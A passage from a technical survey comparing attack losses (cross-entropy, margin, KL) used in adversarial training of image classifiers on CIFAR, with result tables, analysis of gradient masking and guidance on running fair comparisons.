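| AT-margin minus AT-KL | 0.26 | -1.71 |
| TRADES-CE minus TRADES-KL | 0.85 | -0.47 |
| TRADES-CE minus TRADES-margin | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| TRADES-KL minus TRADES-margin | 0.63 | 1.63 |

The advantage of cross-entropy under AT is well supported. Even the smallest of the four gaps, 1.52 points, is more than five standard deviations. Keeping the better of two runs favours the other pairs over AT-CE by at most 0.13 points on average, and AT-CE still wins. TRADES-CE also beats TRADES-margin by more than three standard deviations in both settings, though with only one reported network for each method.

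It is much less clear whether cross-entropy or KL is better under TRADES. The 0.85-point gap on CIFAR-10 alone is about 2.6 standard deviations, which would be fairly convincing as the only comparison, but the table has twelve. With extra data, the gap changes sign and is small enough to be noise. The order of AT-margin and AT-KL on CIFAR-10 alone is also uncertain.

The shared settings also add uncertainty, because they may suit some pairs better than others. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raised AT-CE's robust accuracy by 0.88 points, slightly more than the gap between TRADES-CE and TRADES-KL. Tuning each pair separately could therefore change their ranking. It seems less likely to reverse a gap of two or three points, but nobody has checked.

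### What could explain the fall of AT-margin

The experiment shows only that one set of attacks finds many more errors than another. Gowal and colleagues interpret the unusually large difference as gradient masking and conclude that training with the margin loss causes it. This is plausible, since the imbalance that Ma and colleagues found between the two terms of the margin could make the ten training steps miss nearby errors.

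A narrower explanation is that the network may have learned to resist the perturbations an untargeted margin attack finds while staying vulnerable to others, without its gradients being misleading in general. The weaker test raises the same loss that AT-margin used in training, while the stronger test adds cross-entropy, DLR and targeted attacks. In their work on stopping the training attack early, Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for the opposite case, where networks trained on PGD examples with a radius above 0.075 did poorly under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They attribute this to the two attacks searching in different directions, but did not test that explanation separately.

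Separate results for each attack in the stronger test would help decide between the two explanations, but the published table gives only the combined figure. The two final tests differ in the number of steps and restarts, so the change of loss may account for only part of the drop. Any explanation also has to account for the outer loss, because TRADES-margin trains on the same kind of attack but has a much smaller drop.

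Early stopping may have made things worse for AT-margin. It kept the weights with the best held-out score against a 40-step attack, which is much closer to the weaker test than to the stronger one. If the network's gradients mislead this attack more at some points in training than at others, early stopping will tend to keep the weights from the points where they mislead it most, because the held-out score will be highest there. Choosing the weights with a stronger attack might therefore have given AT-margin a better final result.

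Gowal and colleagues also recommend using strong attacks for early stopping. They make this recommendation when discussing MART, an outer loss that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. One large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% in the stronger test, so large drops aren't limited to training on the margin.

### Why AT-KL has higher clean accuracy

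AT-KL has the highest clean accuracy of the six pairs in both settings. On CIFAR-10 alone, it is 3.4 points above the AT-CE average, with a spread of 1.20 points between runs. With extra data, the lead is only 0.9 points, but the spread is also smaller, at 0.25. The lead is larger than the spread in both settings, so the effect is probably real.

A likely reason is that the KL attack, which can push an image towards its true class, often produces easier training images. Training on them would be closer to ordinary training, which usually gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. But Gowal and colleagues did not test this, and their table does not include the cross-entropy on the images that each attack produced.

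Their experiment on the number of attack steps indirectly tests whether the KL attack is effectively weaker than the CE attack. If it is, AT-KL should resemble AT-CE with fewer steps.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 alone | Robust, CIFAR-10 alone | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-CE, 4 steps | 87.98 | 47.91 | 91.80 | 55.49 |
| AT-KL, 10 steps | 88.21 | 48.53 | 91.86 | 56.89 |
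| AT-CE, 8 steps | 86.32 | 50.05 | 90.99 | 57.93 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, AT-KL is very close to AT-CE with four steps. With extra data, the two still have almost the same clean accuracy, but AT-KL is 1.4 points more robust. A weaker attack therefore seems to be a good part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

### Partial repeats on other data

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no full repeat of the six-pair comparison, whether on other data, under another norm or with another architecture. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and for $\ell_2$ perturbations, but only with their final TRADES recipe. AT-margin's poor result in the stronger test therefore still comes from only one study.

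The closest partial repeat compares TRADES-CE with TRADES-KL. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$ and ten attack steps at the usual radius. With the KL attack, seven of ten random seeds gave what they call unstable networks, whose accuracy was at least eight points higher under 10-step PGD than under the gradient-free Square Attack. They then replaced the KL attack with PGD on cross-entropy and kept the TRADES outer loss. The figures are averages in per cent.

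| Inner loss under TRADES | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, stable runs | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 |
| KL, unstable runs | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 50.26 | 24.22 | 19.98 |

The cross-entropy attack avoided the instability. Its robust accuracy was practically the same as that of the stable KL runs, which fits the inconclusive CIFAR-10 comparison, but its clean accuracy was about three points lower. Gowal and colleagues saw no such drop on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged for the cross-entropy figures, so the precision of this comparison is hard to judge.

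The unstable KL networks show the same reversal as AT-margin. They score higher than the stable ones under PGD but far lower under AutoAttack, so masking can also occur with a KL attack. Li and colleagues also observed that, in some epochs of unstable training, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. In those epochs, the KL attack made the images easier to classify, which its formula allows.

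These results also weaken the assumption that every pair varies as little between seeds as AT-CE. Two runs per pair would often miss an occasional failure. But the risk was probably low in the CIFAR-10 comparison. With batches of 256, Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six there at $\beta = 1$ and none at $\beta = 3$ or 6, and Gowal and colleagues' TRADES-KL networks had small drops between the two tests. On CIFAR-100, however, smaller batches made instability more common.

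In one unstable network, AutoAttack's PGD left an accuracy of 19.2% with cross-entropy and 18.9% with DLR, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 12.2%. The stronger test of Gowal and colleagues includes no gradient-free attack, so it could miss the same problem in AT-margin networks. If those networks do mask their gradients, their true robust accuracy could be even lower than 48.79% and 55.18%. The stronger test agreed with AutoAttack on two published networks, but neither was trained on margin adversaries, so that agreement is only weak evidence that the test is reliable for AT-margin.

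There is less evidence on the margin loss from other training methods. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) compared cross-entropy, KL and a Carlini-Wagner loss as the inner loss in its own method on CIFAR-10, and KL gave less robustness than the other two. Robustness was measured with 10-step PGD, which could not have revealed a reversal like AT-margin's. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that training on margin adversaries made the loss surface slightly flatter than training on cross-entropy ones, mostly when the attack took a single step. A flatter surface would normally suggest less masking, but the paper's evidence is plots around randomly selected test images, which is much weaker than accuracy on a full test set.

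*MMARD* (2025) varied the inner loss in adversarial distillation, where a small student network learns from a robust teacher. When the attack used the teacher's predictions on clean images as its reference, the robustness of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 dropped significantly. As in the KL result under AT, the reference is a clean prediction instead of the label, but here it comes from a different network, so the comparison is loose.

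Other recent work varies only the outer loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) ran the TRADES setup of Gowal and colleagues three times per setting as a baseline for a different objective. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets at a radius of 4/255. It used a cross-entropy attack for both AT and TRADES, so it compares AT-CE with TRADES-CE. TRADES did better overall, as it had on CIFAR-10, but the two were about equal for attention-based networks. An advantage of one outer loss on WideResNets may therefore not carry over to every architecture, and the same could be true of an inner loss.

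## Methods that train on stronger margin adversaries

In the six-pair comparison, AT-margin trained on one ten-step attack per image. An untargeted margin attack can follow the runner-up class and miss an error in another class, so AT-margin's poor score in the stronger test might come from a poor search rather than from the margin loss. Several methods train on more thorough or better guided attacks, but all of them change something besides the inner loss, so a better result is not necessarily due to the margin.

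### BETA-AT: one attack for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues put their argument for margin attacks into practice with BETA, short for "best targeted attack", and call training on it BETA-AT. For each image, one weight update goes like this:

1. For every wrong class $j$, draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_j$.
2. Run a separate attack on each $\delta_j$, raising $z'_j - z'_y$ and projecting back to the allowed set after every step.
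3. Compare the final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest one.
4. Compute the cross-entropy at that perturbation and update the weights to lower it.

Each attack's objective targets the same rival class throughout, so a class that starts far behind still gets a full attack. The outer loss is the same as in plain adversarial training.

This method runs one attack per incorrect class, which means nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. With ten steps per attack, an update on CIFAR-10 needs 91 forward and backward passes instead of 11, plus a few forward passes to compare the margins.

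BETA is a strong attack on fixed networks. With 30 steps per class, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leaderboard networks and ran about five times faster. It helped less as a training attack. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius and tested the best checkpoint of each, picked by early stopping, and the last. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with APGD as the attack.

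| Training | Attack steps per image | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps per class | 45 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps per class | 90 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps per class | 180 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

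With ten steps per class, the best checkpoint of BETA-AT has about the same robust accuracy as that of plain PGD training (44.32% against 44.36%) and is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. Its last checkpoint is 1.5 points more robust than PGD's last checkpoint. Doubling the steps again, to 20, raises robust accuracy by about one point but lowers clean accuracy by more than three points.

The five-step version compares least favorably with PGD training. It takes more than four times as many attack steps per image but is 2.9 points less robust, so attacking more classes evidently doesn't make up for attacking each one too briefly. Five steps may be too few, partly because steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by only 10/255 in total, while the edge it needs to reach can be up to 16/255 away. With a uniform random start, about three in eight pixel values can't reach that edge.

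Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed variant that uses all nine perturbations. It weights the cross-entropy at each $\delta_j$ by

$$\lambda_j = \frac{e^{\mu m_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{\mu m_k}},$$

where $m_j$ is the final margin for class $j$ and $\mu$ is a constant. If two classes reached margins of 0.5 and 0.3 and the rest were far behind, $\mu = 10$ would give them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. This avoids throwing away a perturbation that is nearly as bad as the worst one, which is the situation in which following a single maximiser can raise the worst-case loss. But the weight update then needs nine backward passes instead of one, and the paper gives no results for this variant.

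### Does BETA-AT remove robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues claim that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting and suggest that such overfitting is an artefact of attacking the wrong surrogate. Their measurements do show a large difference between the methods, larger than it appears from the APGD column.

The last checkpoint of PGD training scores 42.62% under APGD but only 39.45% under 40-step PGD, so APGD must have missed many errors on this network. If we take the lowest score across the study's five attacks, PGD training falls from 43.64% at its best checkpoint to 39.45% at its last, while ten-step BETA-AT falls from 44.32% to 44.12% and ends 4.7 points ahead. The word "eliminates" is still a little strong, since five-step BETA-AT loses 1.4 points under 40-step PGD.

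The absence of robust overfitting under BETA-AT is much clearer than its cause. The evidence comes from one architecture on one dataset, with no repeated runs, and BETA-AT differs from PGD training in both the loss and the amount of search. One control would be to run nine cross-entropy attacks per image from random starts and train on the one with the highest loss, which would take the same compute as BETA-AT. If robust overfitting disappeared there too, there would be no reason to credit the margin loss in particular. Nobody seems to have tried this. Another control would be to train with the ordinary untargeted margin attack to the last epoch, without early stopping.

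Reduced overfitting may also have an explanation that has little to do with surrogates. The class that wins the comparison in step 3 may change from one epoch to the next, which would make the perturbations of each photograph more varied and perhaps harder to memorise. The five-step version overfits little, even though its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy suggest fairly easy training images. This is weak evidence for the explanation, or at least against the idea that harder training images are what prevents overfitting.

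### GAMA and its use in TRADES

The guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) of Sriramanan and colleagues maximizes the probability margin plus $\lambda\|p'-p\|_2^2$. They start $\lambda$ at 50 and reduce it to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps.

To show why the penalty fades, they use the function $1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$, which has a low peak of 1 at $x=-1$ and a high peak of about 5.8 near $x=1.37$. Gradient ascent from $x=-2$ stops at the low peak. Adding $(x+2)^2$, which grows with distance from the start, removes the low peak, and the ascent continues to about $x=1.7$. This slightly overshoots the high peak, but the search moves back to it as the added term fades. In the attack, the penalty is meant to get the search past poor local maxima, and it has to fade so that the attack ends by maximising the margin itself.

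GAMA comes in two versions. One uses PGD and the other the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the step and projection with a weighted average:

$$\delta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \ell).$$

If a pixel's perturbation is $+8/255$ and the gradient points down, Frank-Wolfe with $\gamma = 1/2$ moves it to $0$, then $-4/255$, then $-6/255$. After the same three steps, PGD with a step size of $2/255$ would only reach $+2/255$. Frank-Wolfe therefore crosses the allowed range much faster, which matters when the attack has only a few steps.

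The following accuracies, in per cent, are for a published TRADES WideResNet-34-10 under single runs of each attack:

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 56.70 | 55.61 |
| PGD on the logit margin | 55.04 | 54.19 |
| PGD on the probability margin | 54.87 | 53.94 |
| GAMA with PGD | 54.95 | 53.29 |
| GAMA with Frank-Wolfe | 54.27 | 53.38 |

GAMA with PGD finds 0.65 points more errors than the plain probability margin over 100 steps, but no more over ten steps, where Sriramanan and colleagues keep $\lambda$ constant. The ten-step attack outperforms the plain margin only when it uses the Frank-Wolfe update. A network trained on this attack may therefore benefit more from the optimiser than from the loss.

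TR-GAT adds the GAMA attack to TRADES and keeps the TRADES outer loss. Training iterations alternate between the usual ten-step KL attack and ten-step GAMA with Frank-Wolfe. Here the weight of the GAMA penalty doesn't decay but stays equal to the weight of the KL term in the outer loss, which is 5 for ResNet-18 and 6 for WideResNet-34-10.

| Network | Training | Clean | 500-step PGD | AutoAttack |
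|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |
| ResNet-18 | TR-GAT | 81.32 | 53.22 | 49.62 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92 | 55.56 | 53.18 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TR-GAT | 83.58 | 56.89 | 53.32 |

The gain under AutoAttack is 0.87 points on the small network and 0.14 on the WideResNet. By the six-pair study's rough rule for comparing two single runs, 0.14 is well within chance variation and 0.87 is somewhat outside it. Under PGD, the WideResNet's gain is larger, at 1.33 points. The WideResNet comparison slightly favors TRADES over TR-GAT, because the TRADES model was attacked at a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314).

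Sriramanan and colleagues first used the GAMA attack in every training iteration and saw only a small improvement over TRADES. Alternating it with the KL attack worked better. This result counts slightly against the view that stronger margin attacks make better training data, because on that view using GAMA every time should have worked best. It fits better with the finding that attacks on different losses fail on partly different images, so a mixture covers more of a network's weaknesses.

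### Four different baselines for TRADES

The TRADES network in the BETA-AT study scores 43.34% under APGD, while the one in the TR-GAT study scores 48.75% under AutoAttack, which is normally a stricter test. Both are ResNet-18s with a KL weight of 5. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports 46.4% under AutoAttack for TRADES on a close variant of this architecture, and Xu and colleagues report 50.06%, with a KL weight of 6.

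These baselines span almost seven points, several times more than most reported effects of an inner loss. All three versions of BETA-AT would score below the TRADES network of Sriramanan and colleagues, even though two of them beat TRADES in their own study. Differences in training recipe probably explain most of the discrepancy. Comparing numbers from the two papers is not a reliable way to rank BETA-AT against TR-GAT.

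### Why the first gradient matters more in single-step training

A ten-step attack can recover from a bad first step, because one later step can reverse a 2/255 change to a pixel value. A single-step attack moves every pixel value by about the full radius and then stops, so the signs of the gradient at the starting point decide the direction of every change. In the earlier example with three classes, cross-entropy raised pixel A and the margin lowered it, so the two attacks can't produce the same perturbation after one step, though they might after ten.

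That makes single-step training a sensible place to look for an effect of the inner loss. But evidence from fixed networks doesn't show which loss to choose. Attacks that switch losses work best when they start with cross-entropy, but they then have dozens of steps to refine the result with the margin loss. A single-step attack sets the direction and produces the final image in the same step. The two best-known guided methods use different losses.

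### GAT: cross-entropy plus the penalty

Guided adversarial training, or GAT, drops the margin. On CIFAR-10, Sriramanan and colleagues start by shifting every pixel value up or down at random by half the radius. They then take one sign step of size $\epsilon$ on

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\|p'-p\|_2^2$$

and clip the result to the allowed range. In alternate iterations they set $\lambda$ to zero for the attack. The outer loss is cross-entropy on the clean image plus the same penalty, so it resembles TRADES with a squared distance in place of the KL divergence. For ResNet-18, $\lambda$ is 10 and rises to 40 late in training.

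Adding the penalty changes the direction of the step. In the earlier example, with clean logits $(3,0,1)$, perturbed logits $(2,1,0)$ and $\lambda = 10$, cross-entropy alone has weights $(-0.335, 0.245, 0.090)$ on the three logits. With the penalty they become about $(-1.76, 1.59, 0.18)$, because the second class has gained the most probability. The attack now lowers both example pixels, as it does with the margin loss. Although GAT returns to cross-entropy, the penalty can make its attack behave much like a margin attack once the prediction has begun to shift.

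The penalty also shares a weakness with KL: it doesn't know the label. In a two-class problem, a short calculation shows that the combined attack makes the network more confident in the right answer whenever

$$4\lambda\, p'_y\,(p'_y - p_y) > 1.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, this happens if the random start raises the true class's probability from 0.70 to 0.75. Random noise probably moves a robust network's predictions less than that on most images, so the failure may be rare. Still, it may be one reason GAT does better with plain cross-entropy in every other iteration. Sriramanan and colleagues describe the alternation only as a way to make the training images more diverse.

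Their ablations on ResNet-18 vary the attack and the weight update separately. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Outer loss | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with the penalty in alternate iterations (GAT) | Clean cross-entropy + penalty | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| Cross-entropy + penalty | Clean cross-entropy + penalty | 80.22 | 51.50 | 46.52 |
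| Cross-entropy | Clean cross-entropy + penalty | 80.05 | 51.80 | 44.21 |
| Cross-entropy + penalty | Clean + adversarial cross-entropy | 90.21 | 33.57 | 32.29 |
| Cross-entropy | Standard single-step training | 89.24 | 34.23 | 33.16 |
| Probability margin + penalty | The same as the attack | 23.22 | 15.64 | 10.98 |

In the second and third rows, which share the same outer loss, adding the penalty to the attack raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 points, while PGD accuracy falls slightly. This is the reverse of the AT-margin pattern, and evaluating with PGD alone would have missed the improvement. In the fourth and fifth rows, where the outer loss doesn't contain the penalty, adding it to the attack lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. The penalty seems to help only when the weights are also trained to reduce it, which is a small piece of evidence for matched pairs.

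Step size may confound this comparison. GAT takes a step of the full radius after its random start, whereas standard single-step training with a start of this size takes a step of half the radius. If a pixel's perturbation starts at $-4/255$ and moves up, it ends at $+4/255$ under GAT but at zero under the standard rule, which leaves the pixel unchanged. If the cross-entropy ablation used the standard step, part of the 2.3 points is due to the step size.

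The method in the last row fails, but it changes both the inner and outer losses at once. The result suggests that the probability margin is a poor outer loss for training a network, but it provides no evidence about using the margin as the inner loss.

Sriramanan and colleagues also retrained GAT six times. Accuracy under 100-step PGD ranged from 51.70% to 52.35%, with a mean of 52.0% and a standard deviation of 0.22. They present this as a sign of stability, and the runs do agree closely. But the headline figure of 53.08% is higher than all six and almost five standard deviations above their mean, so under PGD a typical GAT network is barely distinguishable from the ablations in the second and third rows. The differences under AutoAttack could be real, but the six reruns have no AutoAttack scores.

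### SEAT: the margin plus a linearity term

The other single-step method keeps the margin. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* introduces SEAT, whose main idea is that a single gradient step works only if the loss is close to a straight line over the distance of the step. It measures the departure from a line by

$$J = \lambda\,\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\big|.$$

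Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the clean image and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.5. If the loss after the step is 1.1, the prediction is off by 0.4, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the term equals 0.2.

The SEAT attack starts from uniform noise and takes one step of 1.25 times the radius to raise the margin plus $J$. This step moves toward inputs where the network is both close to an error and poorly approximated by its gradient. The weight update then lowers cross-entropy plus $J$. To discourage overfitting, the update also uses flooding, which replaces the cross-entropy $c$ with $|c-b|+b$ for a small constant $b$, so that the update raises $c$ whenever it falls below $b$.

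The paper justifies the margin loss by its reputation in single-step training. Oddly, one of the sources it cites for this is the GAT study, which uses cross-entropy.

On an 18-layer residual network, the full method reaches 45.8% under AutoAttack. Accuracy falls to 44.3% without the proposed attack, 44.3% without flooding, and 42.2% without the linearity term. The attack therefore adds 1.5 points, but it combines the margin with the linearity term, so this ablation doesn't isolate the margin's effect. The third ablation helps a little. If it removes the linearity term from both places and keeps the margin attack, the 42.2% is the result for single-step AT-margin with flooding. Ordinary single-step training with cross-entropy and a random start scores 41.5% in the same paper, so the margin and flooding together would add 0.7 points.

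I would not put much weight on these decimals. The paper lists PGD training at 43.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 37.9% under Square Attack, but AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so the same network can't score higher under AutoAttack. The paper also gives GAT only 39.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.3% in GAT's own paper. The rerun used 60 epochs instead of 100 and a slightly different architecture, which may explain some of the gap.

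### A mixed loss designed by an AI agent

An AI agent devised one recent mixture of cross-entropy and margin while working on *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 140 tasks, and in each one the agent must find a better method for one part of a machine-learning system. In the adversarial training task, the agent may rewrite the attack and the outer loss, while the networks, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks stay fixed. The test datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

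GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, wrote an attack that raises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} + \log(1 + e^{m}),$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. Since cross-entropy is the same function of the smoothed margin $\tilde m$, the new loss adds the sharp version to the smooth one. In the three-class example its weights are about $(-0.60, 0.51, 0.09)$. It still pushes up every wrong class, but it favours the runner-up more than cross-entropy does, and it steps down on both pixels. Unlike the plain margin, it loses its gradient when the network is very confident, because both terms flatten out.

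This design is quite reasonable. Lyu and colleagues report that an expert judged it the most distinctive of five agents' methods and said that only GPT-5.4 had explicitly considered the logit margin. They publish no separate score for it. The nearest figure is an average over eight trustworthy-learning tasks, on which GPT-5.4 scored 39.4 and the best human-designed baselines scored 45.6. They also report that Qwen 3.6 Plus's method, which used a KL attack, was the best of the five on both CIFAR datasets.

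Even a score would have been weak evidence about the inner loss, because GPT-5.4 also added a margin term to the outer loss, mixed the clean prediction into the training labels and gave more weight to images with small margins. The Qwen method also changed the outer loss.

### Do any of these results isolate the inner loss?

The table gives each study's results as differences between pairs of networks, subtracting the second network's accuracy from the first's, in percentage points. The studies use different PGD attacks.

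| Comparison | What changes | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-GAT minus TRADES, ResNet-18 | Loss and update rule, in half the iterations | +1.06 | +0.87 |
| GAT's outer loss, attack with minus without penalty | Penalty, perhaps step size | -0.30 | +2.31 |
| SEAT minus SEAT without its attack | Margin and linearity term | +3.88 | +1.50 |
| TRADES, cosine attack minus KL attack | Inner loss | +4.36 | -0.47 |

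BETA-AT isn't in the table because its networks have no AutoAttack scores. The first three rows suggest that a better-designed training attack can raise AutoAttack scores by a point or two, but none of them compares a margin attack with a cross-entropy attack with everything else held fixed.

The last row comes closest to a clean test of the inner loss, though that loss isn't a margin. Xu and colleagues write each class's logit, apart from a constant, as the product of the length of the network's final feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Their attack discards the lengths and raises the cross-entropy computed from the cosines, so that enlarging the logits can't weaken it. The full method also adds a cosine term to the outer loss, but one ablation sets that term's weight to zero, leaving the ordinary TRADES outer loss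 with a different inner loss.

Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 55.23% to 59.59%, but under AutoAttack it went from 50.06% to 49.59%, a difference small enough to be chance, and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The PGD gain therefore does not appear to reflect a real improvement in robustness. One possible reason is that the network's answer depends on the lengths of the weight vectors as well as the cosines. If the true class has a cosine of 0.6 and a rival 0.5, but the rival's weight vector is 1.5 times as long, the rival wins with 0.75 against 0.6, while the cosine attack still scores the true class higher. Training on such an attack may leave errors that depend on the lengths uncorrected.

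## Running a fair comparison and detecting false robustness

Existing methods are enough to test the inner loss directly, by training networks that differ only in one line of the attack. The test is also feasible. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores, so training all six pairs with five random seeds each would take about 45 hours on the same hardware. It is harder to make sure that a difference in scores comes from the loss, and that a high score reflects a robust network rather than a failed attack.

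### What to hold fixed

Pick one outer loss and train one group of networks, or arm, for each inner loss. Everything else stays the same. These values are a reasonable default for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Value in every arm |
|---|---|
| Radius | 8/255 exactly, not the rounded 0.031 |
| Attack | 10 sign steps of 2/255, one start per image |
| Starting noise | Uniform over the allowed range |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Evaluation mode |
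| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, batches of 128, learning rate 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 |
| Schedule | 200 epochs, learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150 |
| Label smoothing | None |

Starting from a uniformly random point matters most for the KL arm, because its attack cannot move if it starts at the clean image. If that arm keeps the small Gaussian noise of the original TRADES code while the others start anywhere in the allowed range, the comparison varies both the loss and the starting point.

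Each arm of the comparison gets ten gradient evaluations per image. KL also needs one forward pass for the clean prediction, but this takes little compute and doesn't extend the search for an adversarial example. Attacking each of the nine wrong classes in turn uses 90 evaluations, so that attack needs to be compared with a cross-entropy arm that also gets 90.

### Settings that can swamp the loss

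Few papers draw attention to their training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists those of 21 published methods. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, and the methods used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update.

The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues' code differ in weight decay, starting noise and the batch-normalisation mode during the attack. According to Pang and colleagues, such slight differences can change robust accuracy by about five points, which is more than any gap between inner losses in the six-pair comparison.

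Most of that seems to come from weight decay. These are their results for a WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training, in per cent:

| Weight decay | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so checking it won't reveal the problem. TRADES is sensitive too. Raising its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.0 to 3.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on the network and the other settings.

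Batch normalisation has a smaller effect by itself. It rescales the values inside a network using a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from running averages over earlier batches in evaluation mode. Across six architectures, switching the mode during the attack changed accuracy by at most 0.56 points under 10-step PGD and 0.34 under AutoAttack, but evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

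Evaluation mode is also preferable when comparing inner losses because it keeps the attack's intermediate steps from changing the running averages. In training mode, each of those steps updates the averages, as Pang and colleagues point out, and the finished network uses them at test time. The inner loss could then affect the network through the averages as well as through the training images.

Weight decay might also interact with the loss. Weaker decay allows larger weights and probably larger logits, and the scale of the logits changes the direction of a cross-entropy attack but not of a margin attack. A ranking at one value of weight decay may therefore not hold at another, so the main comparison is worth repeating at two or three values, with the same tuning budget for each arm.

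Batch size and learning rate should either stay the same or change together. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate, accuracy under PGD fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. With batches of 512 and a learning rate four times as high, accuracy was 55.49%.

### The missing sign step

A bug in the attack can make the margin loss look convincingly better than cross-entropy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. One was a detector for adversarial inputs, which its developers had tested using PGD with cross-entropy and margin losses. At a radius of 0.1, the cross-entropy attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the margin attack more than 32%.

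Tramèr and colleagues normally expect results with the cross-entropy and margin losses to differ by a few points at most, so when they saw a larger gap, they read the code. The attack multiplied the raw gradient by the step size instead of using only the gradient's sign, so the length of each step depended on the loss. The magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient is often 0.00001 or less when a network is confident, and it can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The margin gradient's magnitude tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

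In the usual training attack, with a step size of 2/255 and a gradient of 0.00001, ten raw steps move a pixel value by at most 0.0000008, about one forty-thousandth of the radius. A margin gradient of size 1 could cross the whole radius in four steps. If someone trained with raw steps by mistake, the cross-entropy arm would train on almost clean images wherever the network was confident, and the margin arm would look better for a reason unrelated to its gradient's direction.

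Three quick checks would catch the bug before any long run:

- Multiply the inner loss by 1,000 and rerun the attack with the same random start. With sign steps, the perturbation should be the same except for rounding.
- Run the attack on a network with only two classes. Cross-entropy and the margin should take identical steps.
- Log the average size of the final perturbations in each arm. A much smaller value in one arm suggests that its steps are too short or that its gradients are vanishing.

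### How many images and how many seeds

On $n$ test images, a measured accuracy of $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005,$$

or 0.5 points at 50% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. On a subset of 1,000 images it is 1.6 points, too coarse for most comparisons of inner losses.

For two separate test sets, the error of the difference would be 0.71 points. But both networks face the same images, and they mostly fail on the same ones. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first network is robust, and $c$ the number on which only the second is. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

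$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the networks disagree on 1,000 images, with $b = 550$ and $c = 450$. Their scores differ by 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.32, so the gap is about three standard errors. If the two scores were treated as independent, they would be only 1.4 standard errors apart. Anyone publishing a comparison should therefore save the result for each image, not only the totals.

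This calculation covers the choice of test images but not the variation between seeds, which was 0.23 points for the AT-CE networks of Gowal and colleagues. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the number of runs per arm that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$k = \frac{2 s^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

| True gap (points) | Runs per arm if $s = 0.25$ | Runs per arm if $s = 0.5$ |
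|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 44 |

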